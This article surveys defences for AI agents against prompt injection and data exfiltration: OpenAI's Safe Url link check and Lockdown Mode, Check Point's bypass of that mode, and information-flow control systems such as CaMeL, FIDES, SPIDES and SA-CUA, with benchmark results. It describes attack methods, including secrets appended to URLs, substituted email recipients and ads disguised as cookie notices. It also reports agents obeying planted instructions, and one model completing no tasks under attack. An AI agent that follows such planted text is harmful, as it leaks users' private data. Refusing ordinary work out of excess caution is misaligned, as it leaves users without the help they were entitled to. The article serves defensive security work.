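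OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted websites is not enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first site can miss the real destination. Strict lists also cause frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings.

OpenAI's check, called Safe Url, looks at the exact address instead of the site's reputation:

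1. A crawler collects addresses from public web pages, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to open an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT opens it.
4. If the address is missing, the system tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation and lets the user decide.

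The check works because an address the crawler found independently of any conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. In the expense example, a page of last month's exchange rates is probably in the index. If a misled agent adds an employee's salary to the end of that page's address, the crawler will never have seen the resulting address. A check on the website's name would allow both addresses, but this one allows only the original.

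The address in ShadowLeak should fail the same check because it contained details from the victim's mailbox. OpenAI now applies the check to searches and page visits in Deep Research, and to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser.

Many harmless addresses are not in a public index either. Few people ever see the address of a parcel's tracking page or a document shared by a colleague, and the crawler may not have found a recent news article yet. When an address is missing from the index, the agent has to ask the user or do without the page, and this will happen most often in personal tasks.

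### One guarantee

OpenAI claims only that the check should stop an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" while fetching something. That claim doesn't cover leaks the user approves after a warning, or data sent in an email body or uploaded file rather than in the URL. OpenAI adds that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, so a page in the index can still be the source of an injection.

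Rehberger first reported the underlying problem to OpenAI in early 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. A website's owner still learns which of the site's public pages the agent opened, and that choice can reveal a little information, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. Lampson expected his strict format for bills to leak a little information too. Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in a session, though he had not tested whether OpenAI already does so.

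He is also concerned that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new features. An attacker needs only one feature without the check, and OpenAI has left it out before. It introduced an early version in December 2023, but Rehberger found that its macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

Anthropic uses a different rule for Claude's web fetch tool, based on how an address entered the conversation rather than whether it is public. According to Willison (2026), Claude may open only exact addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. But Claude could also follow links inside a page it had already fetched, even if an attacker had written that page. Ayush Paul used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told him it had already found the problem internally, and Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had removed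 Claude's ability to follow those links.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode gives up many more features for stronger limits. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations such as businesses, schools and healthcare providers. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal and small business accounts. The table follows OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, as of early December 2026.

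| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Way out that this restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | saved copies of pages only | requests to live websites |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them, and does not fetch them from the web | data in an image's address |
| Deep Research | off | the route used in ShadowLeak |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online | off | actions on live websites |
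| Canvas, a workspace for documents and code | the user can't approve network access for its code | data sent by code that the model wrote |
| File downloads for analysis | off | requests to the server that holds the file |

Users can still upload files, generate images and use ChatGPT's memory.

With saved copies, ChatGPT reads pages from OpenAI's own store and sends no live request outside the company's network. If a misled agent requests an address with a secret in it, the request stops at the store and never reaches the attacker's website. The website's owner also doesn't learn which saved pages the agent reads, which closes the small leak that the link check leaves open. However, the user's search results may be old or missing.

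OpenAI warns that in Lockdown Mode, instructions planted in a saved page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong.

Willison (2026) thought the design looked really good because its rules are deterministic, and whether they apply doesn't depend on an AI model that an attacker could mislead. He added that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI came close to conceding this in the February announcement, when it labeled certain network features "Elevated Risk" and wrote that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some of them.

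### What stays open through connected apps

Apps are the main exception. When the mode reached personal accounts in June, it allowed connectors that used data already copied to OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. It blocked live access to connected services and any action that would change something in them. By December, OpenAI's help page said more loosely that the mode blocks live access and such changes "when those actions conflict with its security protections", without listing which actions do.

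In organisations, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available, and Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app. OpenAI advises administrators to judge each action by who could see its result. It recommends against any use of an untrusted app, and against letting a trusted app write anything an attacker might see. It rates both reading from a trusted app and writing something only trusted people can see as medium risks. Reading is a risk because it can supply private data that another action then leaks.

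Asking whether an attacker could see the result, as OpenAI advises, is a better test than asking whether a service is trustworthy. In the January attack on Claude Cowork, before Anthropic added the session-token proxy, Anthropic's API counted as trustworthy even though an upload could end up in a stranger's account. Under OpenAI's test, the upload would have counted as risky because the attacker could see the result. An agent that can email any address also belongs in the high-risk group, since the attacker may be the recipient.

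OpenAI says that data may still leak in Lockdown Mode through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques.

### Who is meant to accept the loss

In February OpenAI said Lockdown Mode was for a few people with unusually high security needs, such as company executives and the security staff of well-known organisations, and that most users did not need it. In June OpenAI widened the intended group to include people who want stricter limits temporarily, for instance while working with sensitive information. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that the trade-off is worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

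According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Executives whose work is sensitive enough to need the mode may also be the people who most want an agent to research a competitor or search their mailbox.

Personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient. But if ChatGPT has already read a stranger's document in that chat, the planted text may still be in the prompt when the blocked features come back on. Starting a new chat would be safer. An organisation can instead apply the mode through a member's role, and its limits then hold even if another of the member's roles allows a blocked feature.

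### Check Point's test of Lockdown Mode

Within months, the security vendor Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*. It involved a feature that displays code in the chat as a web page. OpenAI had introduced these previews in the same month as Lockdown Mode but had not put them on the list of restricted features. The previews ran in their own sandbox, but a flaw let a preview open a window outside the sandbox.

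Anyone can create and share a custom version of ChatGPT. Check Point built one that sent a victim's chat messages to the researchers' server. When the victim used it in one of ChatGPT's desktop apps, this happened without a click or a warning. In a browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview. OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed the permissions behind the flaw. Before publishing on 5 November, Check Point confirmed that the attack no longer worked. Neither company reported any attacks on real users.

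Some coverage made the result sound broader than it was. The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* mentions access to the "entire chat history". Brinsa notes, however, that the demonstration leaked only chat messages, and that Check Point described the exposure of whole histories and uploaded files as a possibility. The title of The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) is accurate for the desktop app but not for the browser.

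In March, Check Point Research had reported another way for data to leave unnoticed, through the container where ChatGPT runs code for data analysis. According to OpenAI's documentation, the container had no direct internet access, but a background service could still carry data out. OpenAI said it had already found the problem itself. It completed the fix on 20 February, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

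Brinsa concludes that in each case OpenAI had blocked only the routes someone had thought to list, and the data left by another. That is a fair criticism of a mode that lists what to turn off, because each new feature stays on until someone adds it to the list. A mode that allowed only approved features would have excluded the previews from the start. Still, both flaws were ordinary software faults that OpenAI could patch without removing a useful feature.

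In the preview leak, unlike in ShadowLeak, the victim's own desktop app made the connection. A company's network controls could in principle have blocked it, but a check on requests from OpenAI's servers could not. An assistant that runs partly in the cloud and partly on the user's computer needs controls in both places.

### An agent that has to send things

Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's desktop agent for programmers. Codex has a separate setting where developers can turn on internet access, list the permitted sites and limit the types of request. Allowing only requests that read pages would stop ordinary uploads, but the agent could still send data in the address of such a request. The exact-address check covers that case, unlike a list of permitted sites.

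The expense example shows what each measure would do for an agent that has to send files. The user wants data to flow only from the expense sheet to the accountant, but the sandbox permits five other flows.

| Control | The flow the user wants | Unwanted flows still open |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist with both addresses | works | 5 |
| Allowlist, with a link check on every request to the exchange-rate website | works | 2 |
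| Lockdown Mode, with live access and uploads blocked | blocked | 0 |

With the link check, the agent can still read the exchange rates, but it can no longer put the contents of any of the three files into an address on that website, apart from the small leak that Rehberger describes. This assumes that the agent can reach the website only through the tool that applies the check. A shell command with its own network access could send a file directly.

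Lockdown Mode would stop all six flows. The agent could still add up the expenses from uploaded files and use a saved page of exchange rates, but the user would have to send the result to the accountant themselves. That may be reasonable for someone who handles very sensitive files, but for most people it removes the part of the job they wanted the agent to do.

Email is a further difficulty because the recipient's software may load images and link previews in the agent's message. PromptArmor found the same weakness in agents' chat messages. The agent's vendor can check the addresses that its own software opens, but it doesn't control what another company's app opens, so it would have to check or remove links and images before the message is sent.

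The link check still allows two unwanted flows, the uploads of the payroll file and the bank statement to the accountant's service. A clear permission prompt could stop them if the user is still reading prompts by then. An automatic rule would work only if the system tracked which file the data came from, even after the model had combined it with other material and written something new.

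## CaMeL and FIDES: tracking where data came from

Information-flow control tracks which file a piece of data came from by labeling the data, and it checks the labels before each action. It can let the expense agent upload the expense sheet to the accountant's service but not the payroll file. Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. In 2025, Google DeepMind built information-flow control into AI agents with a system called CaMeL, and Microsoft did the same with FIDES.

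### The rule

A label records where data came from and who may read it. Write O(x) for the set of people who could have written x, and R(x) for the set of people permitted to read it. When an agent makes something new, z, out of x and y, the system works out the new label from the old ones:

O(z) = O(x) ∪ O(y)

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Anyone who could have written x or y may therefore have influenced z, and only people who may read both x and y may read z. The agent may send data d to a group of recipients T only if all of them are permitted readers:

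T ⊆ R(d)

Many systems simplify the origin to "trusted" or "untrusted", and treat anything made even partly from untrusted data as untrusted.

In the expense example, suppose the user and the accountant may read the expense sheet, the user and the payroll manager may read the payroll file, and only the user may read the bank statement. The rule then allows the one flow the user wants and blocks the other five. If each customer's records carried a label naming that customer as the only outside reader, the rule could also enforce the booking service's restriction, which a list of email addresses could not express.

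The rule also works when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent answers the day's email. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who is not supposed to see them yet, has also emailed Alex. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read what it writes. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent must ask Alex before replying to Marco.

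Reader labels limit what planted instructions can leak, but they don't stop the agent from following those instructions to do other things, such as make a payment. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FIDES, therefore adds a second rule. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data has influenced neither the decision to act nor the details of the action.

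### CaMeL and the substituted recipient

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed two years earlier. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended it. The system works in five steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
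2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from a document or an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planning model never sees the text or the answer.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and carries the labels over to anything the program makes from it.
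5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, and then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Suppose the user writes, "Email the expense report to my accountant. Her address is in the shared contacts document," but an attacker has edited that document.

| Step in the plan | Who could have influenced the result | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the expense report | the user | the user, the accountant |
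| Open the contacts document | anyone who can edit it | the user, colleagues |
| Have the quarantined model find the accountant's address | anyone who can edit the document | the user, colleagues |
| Email the report to that address | the interpreter checks the labels here | |

If the attacker plants an instruction to send the payroll file as well, the instruction has no effect. The planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the document, and the program has no line that uses the payroll file.

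A more effective attack is to replace the accountant's address. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address, and the program follows the user's intended steps, but with the wrong recipient. Keeping the planner away from the document doesn't prevent this, which is the flaw Debenedetti and colleagues found in Willison's original design. The label check before the last step stops the email, because the address came from a document that outsiders can edit and the attacker is not a permitted reader of the report.

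But the accountant's real address would have come from the same document, so a policy based only on origin would make the agent stop and ask the user in the honest case too. Checking the report's permitted readers distinguishes the two cases, but only if the label already lists the accountant's address, taken from a source the attacker can't write to, such as the user's address book.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this check with a sandbox that permits outgoing mail. CaMeL examines each message and where its parts came from.

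CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a task can run for a long time and then fail at a forbidden last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before the first tool call. If some path through the program would break a rule, the checker returns that path to the planning model, which tries to write a better program. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, can still be checked only while the program runs.

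### How FIDES differs

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data and shows the planning model a placeholder. For example, the model might see the date of an email but only a placeholder for its text. The planning model can pass the placeholder to another tool, have a quarantined model work on the stored text, or open the placeholder to read the text itself.

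When the model opens a placeholder, it can choose its next step based on the text inside, which CaMeL's planner can't do. But the whole conversation takes on that text's label, so if the text is untrusted, FIDES blocks consequential actions from then on.

FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. The planning model needs only a yes or no to decide whether to create the entry. A yes or no has no room for planted instructions, so a designer may let the planning model act on it. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting's details, and FIDES passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

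*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same group, allows an action that only sends data if it satisfies either of the two rules. A user can then ask the agent to share a file with someone new, because the decision came from the user. Sending the report to the substituted recipient fails both rules, because the address is untrusted and its owner is not allowed to read the report.

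### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. The benchmark also includes a set of attacks planted in the material the agent reads. The table shows Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The middle column shows the results for an ordinary agent with label checks but no placeholders.

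| | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking tasks completed | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES stopped every attack, but the average completion rate across the four areas fell from 84% to 50%. Part of that loss came from GPT-4o, which often mishandled placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. When the researchers turned off the label checks and kept only the placeholders, 21 attacks succeeded. The attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly.

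CaMeL lost even more usefulness in a later rerun. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system, also called SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code and were promoting a competing design, so CaMeL might do better if its creators ran the test. For comparison, *Kairos* (2026) found that an undefended agent running GPT-4.1 completed 83% of the ordinary tasks, and that 47% of attacks on it succeeded.

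Kolluri and colleagues object to such comparisons because undefended agents are scored as if they could take any action freely, whereas real products make the user approve many actions. They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes with no approvals, one approval and so on. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, runs on top of FIDES and tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can avoid breaking the rules. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approval, and FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals overall.

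AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too old to test current models well. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran one of them 20 times each on Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash without any defence, and it never succeeded. (Fable 5 also completed none of the users' tasks while under attack, so its caution had a price.)

### Agents that operate a screen

Labels work well for tools such as "send email", where the system can check the recipient and the content. An agent that operates a screen instead clicks at a position, and the same click might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. A screenshot also mixes the application's own buttons with text that strangers wrote.

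In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program without seeing the screen. These programs had to cover every situation the planner could foresee, so they averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four on AgentDojo. The researchers report that this approach retained up to 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, when a task counted as done if any of five attempts worked. The figure for first attempts was 28%.

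The planner was safe from planted instructions, but the researchers could still mislead the program. Nearly every plan included a step to close cookie notices, so they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the program clicked it. They call this branch steering, because the attacker picks among branches that the planner wrote. Two extra checks, one against the page's code and one by another model, did not reliably stop it. The test left out CaMeL's data policies, because they have nothing to check in a bare click.

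Later systems give the planner a partial view. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) has website owners mark the parts of a page that strangers can write, and hides those parts from the planner. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends this to private data in browser agents. Site owners also mark which websites may receive each item, and the browser asks the user before any action that breaks a rule.

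Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites with 56 tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the output of any model that has read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, compared with 4.6% to 6.8% against the earlier masking system and 53% to 73% against a system that checks only data moving between sites. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the tasks, depending on the model, with an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The tests used five current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results are much closer to present products than the AgentDojo ones.

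SPIDES labels name websites as readers and can't distinguish between accounts on the same site. A label that permits uploads to a storage service would therefore also permit an upload to a stranger's account there. Files left Claude Cowork in January through this kind of upload.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that doesn't need website owners to label anything. It starts with the whole screen hidden and reveals only the parts that its rules identify as the application's own. If the planner needs a hidden value, such as an email address in a message, SA-CUA works out what the value should be from trusted sources, such as the user's contact book, and compares the two with ordinary software. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a value of their own choosing through, such as their own address in place of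 the accountant's.

The table shows results with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Test | Undefended agent | CaMeL for screens | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks posing as a necessary step: attack success | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Same tasks completed | 95% | 19% | 86% |
| Attacks that swap a value, such as a recipient: attack success | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Same tasks completed | 53% | 19% | 51% |
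| OSWorld tasks completed, no attack | 58% | 8% | 31% |

SA-CUA clearly outperforms CaMeL here, but it performs only about half as well as the undefended agent on ordinary tasks. It hid 56% to 77% of the harmless content on the screen and used 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times with caching. It protects only against manipulation. Seip and colleagues state that the agent could still disclose private information, for example in a public post, so SA-CUA alone does not solve exfiltration.

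They also tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude's own computer-use service with its normal safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed two, both from senders with lookalike addresses. Ten attacks are too few to show that the extra machinery would add nothing for Opus 5 users, because a model that fell for one in five would still resist all ten about 11% of the time.

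### Two simpler approaches

Some designs need no labels. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues with patterns that restrict an agent so that text it reads can't redirect it. In one pattern, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, it settles its plan before it reads anything untrusted. Willison's two-model design is also one of these patterns.

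The researchers acknowledge that such agents can't solve arbitrary tasks, but they may be the best choice for a narrow job. An expense agent that can only send one specific file to one stored address needs no labels, because a planted email can't change the file or the address. But if an agent with a fixed plan looks up the recipient in a document where an attacker has planted an address, it would still write to the attacker.

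Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is simpler still. Within a session, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person should supervise it. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but its third item also covers harmful changes such as deleting files.

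The expense agent needs all three, so under Meta's rule it still requires human approval, which has all the weaknesses that Anthropic's testers showed. Labels can apply the same idea more finely, based on what the agent has actually read. In Microsoft's example, a programming agent that has read both a stranger's comment and a private project may not post publicly. If it has read only public projects, or only private ones, it can finish the job without human approval.

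### Who writes the labels and policies?

Every guarantee above depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, so the zero in their table shows that the checks work when the labels are right. A real company would have to find the fields an attacker could use before the attacker did. The labels for who can read an email may also be wrong, because FIDES lists only its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely.

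Debenedetti and colleagues list having to write and maintain policies as a limitation of CaMeL. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that requiring end users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

Security therefore depends heavily on how a system treats data that no label or rule covers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that its version of FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label leaves a gap that may go unnoticed. SPIDES treats unlabelled parts of a trusted website the same way. SA-CUA hides whatever its rules don't cover, so a missing rule may inconvenience the user but doesn't weaken security.

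Skills, which PromptArmor used in its tests, are particularly hard to label. If the system labels them as trusted, any planted text in them has the user's authority. If it labels them as untrusted, the agent can't follow a skill without breaking the rules.

### When untrusted text decides the next step

Some requests require the agent to act on what it reads, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list that are due today". Costa and colleagues found that the right next step depended on the data in about 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks these tasks on purpose because it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one.

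Limiting the quarantined model to a short answer helps with some of these tasks. But Seip and colleagues argue that even one bit can be enough to steer the planner, and the fake cookie notice supports their argument. Although a yes or no can't contain an instruction, it can still trigger the wrong one of two actions. The agent also can't always check the answer against an independent source. If the user asks it to buy a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's own description is often the only evidence that a laptop does.

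### Labels that spread and exceptions that go wrong

Labels only get stricter as an agent works. The expense agent needs all three files to prepare its report properly. If the planning model reads them, whatever it writes has these permitted readers:

{user, accountant} ∩ {user, payroll manager} ∩ {user} = {user}

The purpose of the task was to send the finished report to the accountant, but the reader rule now prevents the agent from doing so unless someone makes an exception. The agent could still pass on the original expense sheet untouched, because a placeholder keeps its own label.

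Microsoft describes the same problem with tracking where data came from. Once a stranger's text enters the conversation, the rest of the session counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. Microsoft also calls its approval prompts coarse because they stop the action but don't show the user everything behind the decision.

PRUDENTIA asks for approval less often by letting the user vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user approves once instead of ten times. But if an attacker wrote one of the ten, that approval covers it too, and the user has only one chance to notice. Kolluri and colleagues didn't let users do the same for private data, because whether sharing is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Their measurements, like those for FIDES, assume the user makes no mistakes when approving.

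The attacker can also mislead the user. FIDES treats the user's message as trusted, which would include the phishing prompt in Anthropic's exercise. If satisfying either rule is enough, the agent may send the credentials, because the decision came from the user. Requiring both rules would block the transfer, since the attacker is not a permitted reader, but users would also have to change a file's label before sharing it with anyone new.

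### Leaks that the checks miss

FIDES normally checks labels before tool calls and lets the agent's answers through to the user, so it would miss a leak through a displayed answer, as in EchoLeak. Copilot Cowork's message to the user would also pass the reader rule. Microsoft suggests treating a link to an unapproved site as a public channel, which would catch both cases if the developer does so.

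An observer may also learn from the agent's actions. Suppose an agent opens a public page about overdrafts only when the bank statement shows one. The request contains no private figures, but anyone who sees it can guess that the statement shows an overdraft. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak, and its security model leaves out timing and message size. These are examples of the covert channels Lampson described. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would have forbidden nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. Accepting the smaller leak seems reasonable, because one such choice reveals at most a yes or no.

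### First uses in products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers who build their own agents. By default, this version sends untrusted text to a quarantined model instead of the main one.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs on the user's own computer, also has experimental support, which users have to switch on. It keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it after each tool result. GitHub's connector labels public projects as public and untrusted, and private projects as private and trusted. Trusting private projects is convenient but a little permissive, because a colleague may have copied a stranger's text into one.

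The shell is harder to cover than a connector because one command can read many files and contact many addresses. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a shell for AI agents with built-in information-flow control. Copilot CLI's own rules so far apply only to selected tools from GitHub's connector. Microsoft says the program doesn't yet support other MCP servers, so a programmer who also connects a mailbox gets no label checks on the email.
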